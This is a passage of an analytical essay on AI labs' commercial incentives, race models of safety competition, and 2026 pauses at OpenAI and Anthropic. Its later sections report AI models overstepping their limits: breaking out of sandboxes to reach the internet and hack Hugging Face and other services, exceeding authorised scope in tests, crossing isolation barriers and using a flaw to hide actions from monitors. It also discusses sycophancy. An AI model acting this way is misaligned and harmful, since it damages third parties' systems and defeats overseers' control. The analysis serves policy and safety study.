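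According to *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026), OpenAI chooses advertisements with a custom model that infers what the user wants from several turns of the conversation and then runs an auction. OpenAI can therefore earn more when people tell ChatGPT more about their plans, even if it never sells their conversations. This does not show that advertising has changed ChatGPT's answers, but outsiders would struggle to detect a small change because OpenAI updates the product so often.

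### Free users as a route to business customers

Anthropic has decided not to carry advertising in Claude. It gives up less revenue than OpenAI would by doing the same, because it earns far less from subscriptions than from usage fees. The Decoder reports that OpenAI expects its consumer business to bring in around $150 billion by 2030 and aims for 2.75 billion weekly users.

Anthropic values individual users more for the business sales they lead to than for their subscriptions. Suppose, again with invented figures, that one in every 200 people who use Claude at home persuades an employer to spend $100,000 a year on it. That averages $500 a year in business sales for each of the 200, about twice the $240 a year from a $20 monthly subscription. At that rate, Anthropic could afford to serve many people who never pay it anything.

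Subscriptions don't reward long conversations the way advertising does, but they still reward being liked. A programmer may recommend Claude because it praises her code. Her employer has more reason to notice if the code doesn't work, so flattery that makes the code worse could lose the lab the larger sale to the employer. This is a much weaker check on flattery in personal advice, which the employer never sees.

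Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Anthropic developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, three years before OpenAI's failed update. The test did not eliminate sycophancy from Anthropic's models, and one of them, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was among the 11 that Cheng and colleagues examined. Anthropic could also change its mind about advertising if business sales slowed, as Altman did when OpenAI's costs rose.

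## Why competition can make delay expensive

Anthropic's business customers can switch to a rival that offers a better or cheaper model. In a draft prospectus that Reuters saw in September 2026, the company said that new models drive usage and revenue, and that it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases to stay competitive, according to The Indian Express. A lab that spends an extra month on testing breaks that cadence, and if its rivals don't do the same, it may lose customers without making the industry much safer.

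### New models, falling prices and open-weight rivals

Models less than six months old brought in over 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. A late release would presumably cost the company a smaller share of its sales, since many customers who moved to the newest Claude would probably have kept paying for the old one if there had been nothing newer. Growth after a good model comes out is more informative. Anthropic lists Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, among the reasons its quarterly growth rose from 48% to 132% in early 2026, according to Digiday's *Anthropic’s ad bill is soaring, according to IPO filing* (2026). Claude Cowork, a product for office work, came out in the same period, so the increase can't all be attributed to Opus 4.5.

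The price of processing text also fell 97% from the end of 2024 to autumn 2026, from $17 to 50 cents (presumably per million tokens), or about 15% a month, according to Morningstar data cited by Yeni Şafak. Part of the fall may reflect customers moving to cheaper models, since Anthropic cut the price of Opus by only 20% in September, though OpenAI had made a fivefold cut in July. Malik Ahmed Khan, an analyst at Morningstar, says that even a 90% price cut would not shrink total spending on AI if usage kept growing at its current pace. The industry can therefore survive falling prices, but each lab still has to win its share of the new usage.

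Labs also compete with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. These trail the best closed models by only about four months, according to Epoch AI figures reported by Yeni Şafak. If a lab can charge a premium only until an open-weight model catches up, and releasing late doesn't change that date, a month's delay shortens the premium period by about a quarter.

However, customers don't abandon a closed model as soon as a free one matches it. Open models handled more than half of the text traffic on the developer platform Vercel in August, up from 13% in April, but Anthropic still received nearly two thirds of the spending. Many developers seem to use open models for bulk work and pay for Claude for harder work. The bigger threat to Anthropic may come from OpenAI and Google, and none of the three has held the lead for long.

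### What a month of delay has to achieve

Let R be the sales a lab loses by waiting a month, and m the share of those sales it would have kept after costs. Let L be what the lab would lose in an accident, and Δp the amount by which the extra month reduces the probability of one. Waiting pays if

Δp × L > m × R.

Suppose the delay loses $1 billion of sales and the lab would have kept 45% of that, which is what Anthropic had left after its compute bill in the first half of 2026. The delay then costs $0.45 billion. If an accident would cost the lab $20 billion, waiting pays only if it reduces the probability of an accident by more than 2.25 percentage points. If the accident would do $200 billion of harm in total, and the lab had to count all of it, 0.225 points would be enough. (Apart from the 45%, these figures are invented.)

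A delay that reduced the probability by one percentage point would cost the lab $0.45 billion and prevent an average of $2 billion of harm. But only $0.2 billion of that harm would fall on the lab, so it would release the model without the delay.

The result depends heavily on what the delay does to sales. The table compares three assumptions.

| Effect of the delay | Profit lost | Reduction needed if the lab counts $20bn | Reduction needed if it counts $200bn |
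|---|---|---|---|
| $1bn of lost sales at a 45% margin | $0.45bn | 2.25 points | 0.225 points |
| $1bn of lost sales, with the chips already paid for | up to $1bn | up to 5 points | up to 0.5 points |
| Growth set back by a month, counted over a year | about $3.6bn | about 18 points | about 1.8 points |

The last row uses Anthropic's third-quarter figures. Revenue averaged about $5.6 billion a month and grew by 13–14% a month. If a late model set that growth back by a month, later revenue would be about 12% lower than without the delay. Even if revenue then stopped growing, the lost sales would total about $8 billion over a year.

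This is a pessimistic assumption, because a good model could win the customers back. But a delay might compound. Rai reports in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* that Anthropic told investors each version of Claude helps to build the next. A lab that stops training a model therefore postpones the model's successors too. If the lab only holds back the public release, its researchers can keep using the model in the meantime, which avoids much of this further delay but still carries the risk of using an untested model inside the company.

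L depends partly on liability law and on how much the lab has to lose. Δp depends partly on the lab's rivals, because if customers buy an equally dangerous model from one of them instead, the delay may barely reduce the risk of an accident. A lab deciding whether to wait therefore has to guess what other labs will do, and economists study such decisions with game theory.

### A race between two labs

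*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known formal model of an AI race. Several teams, here called labs, compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each lab has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down. The lab with the highest score wins, and its AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

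A safe AI is worth 1 to the lab that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival builds a safe AI first, a lab gets 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much the lab minds losing. At e = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Take two labs with μ = 1 and e = 0.8, neither of which knows its own capability or its rival's. Both start at the same safety level s, and one of them considers lowering its level by 0.01. This raises its chance of winning by one percentage point. Winning is worth s to the lab and losing is worth 0.2s, so the extra chance is worth 0.01 × 0.8s = 0.008s. But the lab would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases its AI is now 0.01 less likely to be safe. That costs 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005. The gain equals the cost when

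0.008s = 0.005, so s = 0.625.

When precautions are above a level of 0.625, each lab gains by cutting its own. At 0.625, neither lab can do better by changing only its own level, which economists call a Nash equilibrium. The probability of disaster is then 37.5%.

When both labs cut safety, each still wins half the time, but its expected payoff is 0.375, compared with 0.6 if both had stayed at complete safety.

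For n labs, the equilibrium safety level is

s = μ ÷ (e × n),

up to a maximum of 1. More enmity lowers safety because winning matters more. More labs lower it because each lab is less likely to win, so it has less to lose from building an unsafe AI, while cutting precautions improves its chances by just as much as before. A higher μ raises safety, because a lab that cuts its precautions is then less likely to overtake a more capable rival.

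Armstrong and colleagues also found that information can make the race more dangerous. If each lab knows only its own capability, the least capable labs cut precautions the most. If every lab knows every capability, the leader's safety level depends on the size of its lead. In the example, a leader ahead by 0.2 chooses a safety level of 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25, because at any higher level the runner-up would gain by cutting its own precautions to overtake it. A leader ahead by 0.8 or more can be completely safe without being overtaken.

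The table gives the probability of disaster, calculated from their formulas.

| Labs | Enmity | μ | No lab knows any capability | Each lab knows its own | Every lab knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 | 1 | 37.5% | 63.0% | 58.7% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50.0% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| 3 | 0.8 | 1 | 58.3% | 71.2% | 68.8% |
| 2 | 0.8 | 2 | 0% | 27.0% | 34.7% |

Adding a lab usually raises the risk of a disaster, but it can lower the risk when each lab knows only its own capability and capability matters enough. In that case, only weak labs take chances, and a weak lab is less likely to win against many others. The percentages follow from arbitrary units and are not estimates of the real probability of a disaster.

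Some experimental evidence suggests that weak competitors take more risks. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development in a simplified race. Those who had fallen behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option, and players also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. However, the participants were playing a game and had no company or customers to lose.

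### When safety competes with performance

Armstrong and colleagues give each lab a fixed capability, but real labs buy much of theirs. In Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, each lab buys compute and divides it between performance and safety. Their equations for performance p and safety s are

p = B × (performance compute)^β

s = A × (safety compute)^α × p^(−θ).

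A and B measure how productive the lab is, and α and β measure how quickly safety and performance improve with more compute. Safety, s, is the odds of avoiding a disaster, so s = 9 means odds of nine to one, or a 90% chance of avoiding one. The important term is θ, which measures how much harder it becomes to make a system safe as its performance rises.

Suppose compute becomes cheaper and a lab doubles what it spends on both purposes, with α and β both 0.5. If θ is 1.5, the odds of avoiding a disaster fall from 9 to about 7.6, or from a 90% chance to 88%. If θ is 0.5, the odds rise from 9 to 10.7, or a 91% chance. Jensen and colleagues find that, for identical labs, more expensive compute improves safety only if θ is greater than α ÷ β. Nobody has measured θ for frontier models, so there is no general answer to whether cheaper chips make labs safer.

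Helping a cautious lab can also make AI less safe. In these calculations, a very large subsidy to one lab makes the world safer because it puts the lab far enough ahead to concentrate on safety. A smaller subsidy can make the race closer instead. Jensen and colleagues found that subsidising a lab that was much more worried about safety than its rivals usually helped, but subsidising one that was only somewhat more worried often made things worse. So even if Anthropic is more careful than its rivals, Amazon and Google do not necessarily make AI safer by financing its chips.

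A breakthrough in safety may reduce risk less than expected. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes a related model by Trager and four colleagues in which labs learn to make their systems safer, but the systems they release are as risky as before. Labs can use the safety improvement to build more powerful systems sooner.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) simulates three competing labs and finds that they offset part of the benefit of better safety research by speeding up. When safety research becomes 25% more productive, the simulated probability of a catastrophe falls from 75% to 66%. It would fall to 63% if the labs kept their original speed.

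### When rivals might slow down together

Gan calculates how much safer one more month of delay has to make the world before a lab will accept it. If a common rule binds every lab, the month only has to make up for the money arriving later, at a discount rate r. A lab that decides for itself needs a reduction of

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π.

N is the number of labs, κ measures how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning the main commercial prize, and π is that prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. The first term contains N because each lab counts only its own share of the risk it creates. The second term is the prize money each lab hopes to take from the others.

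With three labs, r = 0.25%, κ = 7.5% and π = 0.5, the lab needs

3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5 = 8.25%.

Under a common rule it would accept the delay for a reduction of 0.25%, about a thirty-third as much. (Gan measures these reductions in cumulative hazard, which is close to the probability when the risk is small.)

In the simulation, three racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that can automate software engineering for machine learning to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. A shared rule would stretch this to 69 months and reduce the probability to 6%. The probability is 53% with two labs racing and 81% with four.

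The 75% and the 18 months are assumptions taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan sets κ so that the labs race at that speed. The simulation therefore can't show how dangerous AI is or how fast labs will go. It also leaves out the money labs earn from customers during the race, which is most of what a month's delay costs Anthropic today. The simulation is useful because it shows that one lab's willingness to wait may reveal little about what all of them would accept together.

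Askell, Brundage and Hadfield discussed competition between AI developers in 2019 without a formal model. Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models whether two profit-seeking labs would ever slow down without a government forcing them to. In the model, safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed, and each lab can either race at full speed or keep pace with safety knowledge. If either lab's capability gets ahead of safety knowledge, both labs risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

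Suppose a lab's own progress at full speed raises its profit by 30% a year and its rival's progress lowers it by 20%, so profits grow by 10% a year if both race. Safety advances half as fast, so profits grow by 5% a year if both keep pace with it. Both labs are then better off keeping pace once racing carries a disaster risk of more than about 5% a year. (The figures are invented.)

Two competing labs may race because a lab that slows down alone loses profit to its rival. Fudenberg and Koh find that the labs race when risk is low and keep development in step with safety when risk is high. At intermediate risk, each lab's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do, so either outcome is possible.

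*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes, much more bleakly, that labs race however large the catastrophe might be. The harm is the same whichever lab deploys first, so it doesn't affect a lab's choice between deploying and letting a rival do it. The disagreement is over whether a lab that holds back makes a disaster less likely. Holding back achieves little if a rival will carry on regardless, but a rival that also fears for its business may stop too if it can see that the first lab has stopped.

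Trust and monitoring matter most in *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), which models two labs that can each stop development permanently. If each lab sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by a certain level of capability. If they find out too slowly, they may race until disaster strikes. They always race to disaster if each thinks it likely enough that the other would never stop. Better monitoring can hurt, because a lab that expects to see its rival stop soon may wait for the rival to stop first.

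Armstrong and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite result, that labs are safest when they know least, because in their race each lab chooses its safety level once and can use information only to judge how close the race is. Fudenberg and Koh's labs can respond to each other, so information also makes it harder for a lab to break an understanding unnoticed. Frontier labs release several models a year and watch one another closely, so they have many chances to respond. But they can also hide their most capable models inside the company, and *Cooperating against Catastrophe* shows that this makes restraint harder to sustain.

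At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would join. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Neither man risked losing sales by saying this, and their statements don't show what they would do if offered such an agreement.

### How the AI market differs from a race

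In the simplest model of a race, every precaution slows a lab down, but some precautions also improve the product. Jensen and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which few people would buy unless they were both capable and safe. In that case, θ in their equations would be low or even negative. A month spent on precautions that protect the customer might win more sales than it loses. But *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that customers struggle to judge how safe an AI system is and may choose by features and performance instead. According to Yeni Şafak, Anthropic warned investors that its precautions could make its models improve more slowly than those of less cautious rivals.

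A lab that sells new models every few months also has a reputation to protect. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), two developers compete over many rounds and divide the market according to their speed. If customers find out that a developer has ignored safety, it earns nothing in that round. Suppose skipping precautions makes a developer 50% faster, which raises its market share from 50% to 60% against a careful rival. Ignoring the cost of the precautions themselves, cheating pays only if

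0.6 × (1 − chance of exposure) > 0.5,

so the chance of exposure has to be below about 17%. If exposed developers lost only half their sales, cheating would pay up to a 33% chance of exposure. Reputation therefore protects the public best where outsiders can detect carelessness and customers are willing to leave because of it.

The models also differ on whom an accident harms. Armstrong and colleagues assume that a disaster hurts every lab equally, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out. In *To regulate or not* (2019), an earlier version of the repeated race, only the careless developer suffers. A commercial accident could have either effect. If customers moved from the careless lab to its rivals, every lab would have a stronger reason to be careful. But the public might lose trust in the whole industry, and Anthropic fears being "grouped with other industry participants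 and judged similarly", according to Digiday.

Suppose an accident at any one of three labs would cost each of them $20 billion. A lab that counts only its own loss would still want the $0.45 billion delay to reduce the chance of an accident by 2.25 percentage points. The three together would lose $60 billion, so a reduction of 0.75 points would justify the delay for the group. Shared losses give labs a reason to agree on common precautions and monitor one another, but each would still prefer that the others pay for the precautions.

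Finally, several labs can do well at once. Customers can use more than one model, and a lab that falls behind can catch up with its next release. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models two countries instead of companies, the loser of a safe race misses out only on the winner's advantage, which can be small. The paper argues that self-interest could then lead both countries to support a moratorium. In Gan's simulation, making a head start matter half as much lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 49%.

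Open-weight rivals have two opposite effects. They shorten the time in which a lab can charge extra for a new model, which makes each month of delay more expensive. But labs gain less by getting ahead if others can quickly copy any advance. In Gan's extreme case, where every lab publishes its findings at once, nobody can get ahead and the labs slow down as much as they would under a common rule. Real open-weight models arrive months later, and downloading a model doesn't reveal all the research behind it, so the leading labs still have a head start and a reason to race for it.

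Labs also act on how much they expect winning to be worth in the future. In the 2026 market, leads appear short and several companies appear able to prosper. But thezvi reads Anthropic's prospectus as a plan to have Claude improve its own successors, and as a claim that the company will lose to its rivals if it doesn't. If Anthropic believes that, it will treat even a short delay as a threat to its survival.

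## How the labs have timed tests, releases and pauses

In 2026 Anthropic held up the training of a new model for more than a month, and OpenAI interrupted its training twice and shelved a flagship it had planned to sell. This is not what one would expect from a lab that sees a short delay as a threat to its survival. Both companies had earlier loosened their safety promises, partly because of their rivals.

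### Looser promises, April 2025 to February 2026

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days to check its newest models for dangerous abilities, compared with months for earlier models. OpenAI was about to release o3, and people familiar with the testing blamed competition for the hurry. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work more efficient. Both accounts could be true, because a computer can run a fixed set of questions overnight, but people need time to discover dangers that nobody has written a question about. Someone who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months.

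In the same month, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, its own rules on which dangerous abilities to test for and which safeguards a model then needs. A new clause lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The clause sets sensible conditions, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them. Before making an adjustment, it must confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment and conclude that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

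In September 2023, when it was worth about $4 billion, Anthropic made a firmer promise to pause development if its models advanced faster than its ability to keep them safe, according to the Tech Trenches blog post *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* (2026). It removed that pledge in February 2026, the same month it raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion. The new policy contains "Frontier Safety Roadmaps", goals that Anthropic publishes and grades itself against. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". He argued that one company's pause would not make the world safer while others kept developing rapidly.

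Tech Trenches lists the dates of the valuations alongside those of the promises, but concedes that this can't show that one caused the other. Anthropic's value was rising so fast that almost any decision would have coincided with a record valuation. Kaplan's explanation is better evidence of commercial pressure, because he himself named competition as the reason.

His argument works best for a long pause. If a lab stops for a year, its rivals take its customers and build the dangerous model anyway. But a lab that stops for three weeks to repair a leaky test environment prevents accidents of its own, whatever its rivals do. The old pledge covered both long and short pauses, and Anthropic could have kept it for the short ones. Both labs paused briefly several times within the year, so removing the pledge didn't stop Anthropic from pausing, but it meant outsiders could no longer count on Anthropic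 to do so.

The two changes could also reinforce each other. OpenAI's policy allows it to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a risky system, and Anthropic no longer promises to pause while its rivals continue. If either company lowered its safeguards, the other could cite its own published policy as a reason to do the same.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. According to Tech Trenches, the company said the model could find thousands of unrepaired security flaws, in all the leading browsers and operating systems. Anthropic considered it too dangerous for the public and limited access to about 40 companies. Partners used it to find and close vulnerabilities, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO*. Anthropic thereby gave up whatever it could have earned from other customers while it was growing fast and preparing to raise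 more money.

Concern for safety explains the programme's design well. Once a defender has fixed a security flaw, attackers can't use it, so a head start of a few months does lasting good. Fear of liability would have led to much the same decision, since Anthropic could have been sued and alarmed its customers if criminals had used its model to break into a hospital's computer systems.

A shortage of compute may have made the decision easier. Without enough capacity, Anthropic "cannot sell the intelligence", an analyst says in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, and for much of 2026 the company was already turning customers away. But a shortage alone would have given Anthropic no particular reason to choose customers who could repair software, since it could have charged more or kept a waiting list instead.

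Anthropic also had other models to sell. Its revenue more than doubled in the second quarter, while Mythos Preview was unavailable to most customers, so holding it back may have cost little. The warning may even have been good advertising, because calling a model too dangerous to sell implies that it is very capable. Tech Trenches mentions one analysis that treats the warning as an attempt to raise Anthropic's valuation before it went public. However, the 40 companies could check for themselves whether the model found real security holes.

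An unauthorised group got around the restriction on the day of the announcement, reaching the model through a contractor's access to a supplier's systems.

Two months later, the American government imposed a much more expensive restraint. On 12 June it ordered Anthropic to suspend its two most powerful models, according to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, an essay by itbb written while the models were still offline. The essay distinguishes this from a pause that a company governs itself, which would hold back the next model instead of withdrawing the last one. When Anthropic and OpenAI chose to pause in 2026, they kept selling their existing models.

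### OpenAI's first pause, after the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing a group of models in a sandbox, an isolated software environment, without their usual safety guardrails. The models exploited a software vulnerability to reach the internet, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models, and into four other services that OpenAI did not name, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

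A long interruption would have come at a bad time for OpenAI, which was preparing to launch its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, and had been overtaken by Anthropic in May as the most valuable AI start-up. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes the company's response to the break-in. OpenAI immediately stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It restored a more limited route "fairly quickly" and then reviewed each type of work separately. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training rewards good results, on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold, though smaller training runs and evaluations continued.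 OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, according to its later post *Path to Astra*.

The company's stated reasons were the break-in and early evidence that Astra might be "critical" for cybersecurity, the highest danger level in its framework. It insisted that the new measures were more than a reaction to the break-in, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). That may be true of the later measures, but the first ones were plainly a reaction.

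OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figure. For a rough sense of scale, the company paid Microsoft $10.59 billion for research and development in 2025, or $29 million a day. If all of that money had bought chip time and all the chips had sat idle for two weeks, the pause would have wasted about $410 million. The real cost could be higher, because OpenAI's spending has grown since then, or far lower, because the pause covered only part of the research and other projects could use the chips.

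The new monitoring may cost more than the pause. Automated detectors now watch frontier models as they work during training, and pass anything suspicious to larger models for investigation. If the staff on call can't rule out a serious breach within 30 minutes, they are supposed to stop the run. OpenAI estimates that this adds roughly 20% to the inference compute it monitors. Over a year, that is the equivalent of

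0.20 × 365 = 73 days

of the monitored work, several times the length of the pause.

A shortage of compute is a poor explanation for this episode. A lab trying to save chips would be unlikely to add a fifth to its bill for monitoring, and Axios reports that OpenAI also increased the compute it uses to study how its models reason. Liability is harder to rule out as a motive. OpenAI's software had broken into other organisations' computers, and a second break-in from the same environment would have been much harder to defend in court, so the company had good reason to fix its sandboxes even if it cared only about itself.

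OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. The pause may have delayed the launch by a few weeks, but OpenAI doesn't seem to have dropped any product because of it.

### A call for slower progress and a release to answer Astra

Astra arrived at a bad time for Anthropic, whose growth slowed sharply that quarter. thezvi writes that people disliked Anthropic's recent models Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, and that Astra was impressive.

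On 12 September, Amodei called on the industry to slow down together. Altman and Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, echoed him, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing*. A week later, Reuters reported that Anthropic was considering a release to counter Astra. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 before the end of the month, and thezvi considered it clearly the best model on sale in late October.

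This is consistent with what Amodei had asked for, even if it looks hypocritical. He wanted every lab to slow down and had not offered to hold back alone. The report is good evidence that Anthropic considers its rivals when it chooses a launch date. It is much weaker evidence that competition reduced Anthropic's safety precautions, since a lab can bring forward the launch of a model that it has already finished testing. To show that, one would need to know how long Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 and whether it tested earlier models for longer.

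### OpenAI's second pause

OpenAI's repairs after July failed. On 20 September, a research model in a supposedly offline environment used a configuration error to reach the internet, where it contacted another company's chatbot. Kahn (2026) reported within the week, in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, that OpenAI had stopped training its most capable models.

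OpenAI paused reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models for 11 days and resumed both on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced the resumption only on 23 October.

During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. After July, it had kept these environments connected to a few services for tasks such as logging and checking passwords. The agents found vulnerabilities in almost all of these services. They also moved between systems and found ways to communicate across barriers meant to separate them. OpenAI fixed the vulnerabilities, and says the agents found no easy way to reach the internet while hiding from its monitors.

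The results suggest that OpenAI restarted its training in August before the environment was secure. Commercial pressure could explain this, since Astra's launch was only weeks away, but it could also have been an honest mistake, since it is hard to find every hole at the first attempt. OpenAI was more cautious after the second escape. It now trains its frontier models without internet access, and intends to do so until it has adequate safeguards. This presumably makes it harder to train agents for work on the web, which is part of what customers pay for. Because the restriction has no end date, it is stronger evidence of restraint than the 11 days of lost training.

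By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Here too, concern for safety and fear of liability would lead a lab to act the same way.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, but held it back in late September after what the Los Angeles Times calls a poor showing in safety evaluations. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

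The decision left GPT-6 Astra competing with newer models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 beat it on some coding tests, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon launched at a lower price and overtook it on a widely followed index of model quality, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026).

OpenAI could still sell GPT-6.1 Sol, a smaller model of the same generation, for $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. Sol could keep customers from leaving, but it couldn't replace the flagship's revenue, because a customer who switched from GPT-6 Astra would have paid OpenAI 80% less for the same number of tokens.

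However, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a new Sol on 17 November, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026). Customers waited only two and a half to seven weeks longer for a new flagship, depending on when in October the company had meant to launch GPT-6.1 Astra.

The previous section's rule for delays can be applied to this case. Suppose GPT-6.1 Astra would have raised OpenAI's sales by 5%. At a run rate of $50 billion, the lower of the two figures in the press, seven weeks without it would have cost

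$50 billion × 7/52 × 5% = about $340 million in sales.

If OpenAI would have kept 45% of that, it gave up about $150 million. If an accident would have cost it $20 billion, shelving the model was worth the lost income as long as it reduced the chance of an accident by at least about 0.75 percentage points. The 5%, the 45% and the $20 billion are assumptions. A reduction of that size is easy to believe, because the model had just failed a test of whether it stays within its authority and the company's agents had escaped twice since July.

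OpenAI may therefore have needed no special concern for the public to make this decision. Buyers also care about this fault, because an agent that exceeds its instructions can delete a customer's files as easily as it can break into a stranger's server. A better test of a lab's restraint would be a model that served its customers perfectly and endangered only other people.

A shortage of compute is a possible motive too, though there is no sign of one in OpenAI's conduct that month.

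The prospect of a cheaper successor may have mattered more. On one test of professional work, GPT-6.2 Astra beat GPT-6 Astra at less than a third of the cost per task. If OpenAI already expected such a model within weeks, it had little reason to launch a faulty one first.

The new model is not clearly safer in every respect. OpenAI rates both GPT-6.2 models "critical" for cybersecurity. Astra is also its first public model rated "high" for self-improvement, the ability to speed up the development of new AI, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). OpenAI responded with wider monitoring and stricter filters. Filters stop dangerous requests from users but do little to stop an agent that goes beyond a harmless request. Preventing that depends largely on the monitoring and on how the company trained the model.

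### Anthropic's delay to pre-training

Anthropic disclosed in its 26 October prospectus that it had delayed pre-training a new frontier model by more than a month to strengthen its protection against theft of model weights and intellectual property, according to a Reuters report in NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. Pre-training is the first long stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data. Anthropic warned investors that such pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors.

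The cost depends on whether the lost month delayed the launch. If it set Anthropic's growth back by a month, the lost profit would be about $3.6 billion over a year, the previous section's pessimistic estimate. If researchers spent the month on experiments that improved the model, the company may have lost very little.

Better security protects the public, but it also protects Anthropic's most valuable property, and the company named intellectual property as one of its reasons. Even a lab with no interest in anyone else's safety would want to stop a competitor from copying a model it was about to spend heavily on.

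A shortage of compute could also have made the delay cheaper, because chips that weren't training the new model could serve customers. Anthropic was paying high prices for extra capacity in the third quarter, but the press reports don't give the date of the delay, so we can't check whether it coincided with those high prices. There is also no sign that Anthropic had a substitute for the new model, apart from the Claude models already on sale.

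Anthropic also interrupted other work after four of its models gained access to outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. It suspended some cybersecurity evaluations it normally runs before a release and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026). Stopping a dangerous test is prudent, but the lab then knows less about the model. If a launch is approaching, it must either wait for a safer test or release the model with less evidence.

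### Why both labs want to slow down together

Kaplan's reason for dropping the pledge to pause is also the main argument for labs coordinating their pace. In June 2026, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic wrote that the world should keep the option of slowing AI development. They said Anthropic would pause if its competitors at the frontier verifiably did the same. OpenAI likewise describes keeping capable systems under control as "a challenge the whole field will need to address".

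Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic will never have to keep such a promise, because at least one competitor will always refuse. This is a fair criticism of a promise with no further terms. A lab that wanted an agreement could make its offer easier to test by saying how long it would pause, which competitors would have to join and what proof it would accept.

If the same rules bound every lab, the labs would not need to trust one another. Also in June, Anthropic (2026) proposed that frontier developers should have to test for catastrophic risks, show how they had reduced them, publish the results and answer to a government agency with the power to act. Critics suspect the leading labs of wanting rules that keep newcomers out. Anthropic's proposal partly addresses this concern because the full rules would apply only to very large developers, identified by their revenue and spending.

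The two labs have promised much less on their own. According to thezvi, the only part of Amodei's programme that Anthropic will carry out by itself is accepting embedded evaluators, who are outside experts working inside the company. Altman promised to match this commitment, according to the news agency ANI. Evaluators slow a lab down far less than a pause does, so the labs can accept them without waiting for their rivals.

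Outside reviews can be useful. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, examined OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review earlier in 2026. They found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs when they published their findings in October.

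Both labs have also shown that they will pause for a few weeks after a security failure. Joint pacing could require a far longer wait. In Gan's simulation, a common rule added more than four years to the race, and no lab has offered to wait that long alone.

An agreement would also need faster reporting than OpenAI gave in September. The public learned of its second pause several days after it began, and learned that it had ended 22 days after training resumed. A rival that had paused alongside OpenAI and relied on public announcements would have stayed paused for three weeks while OpenAI trained its next model. Embedded evaluators could prevent this, but only if the labs let them tell competitors when training stops and starts.

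## What safeguards cost and what they earn

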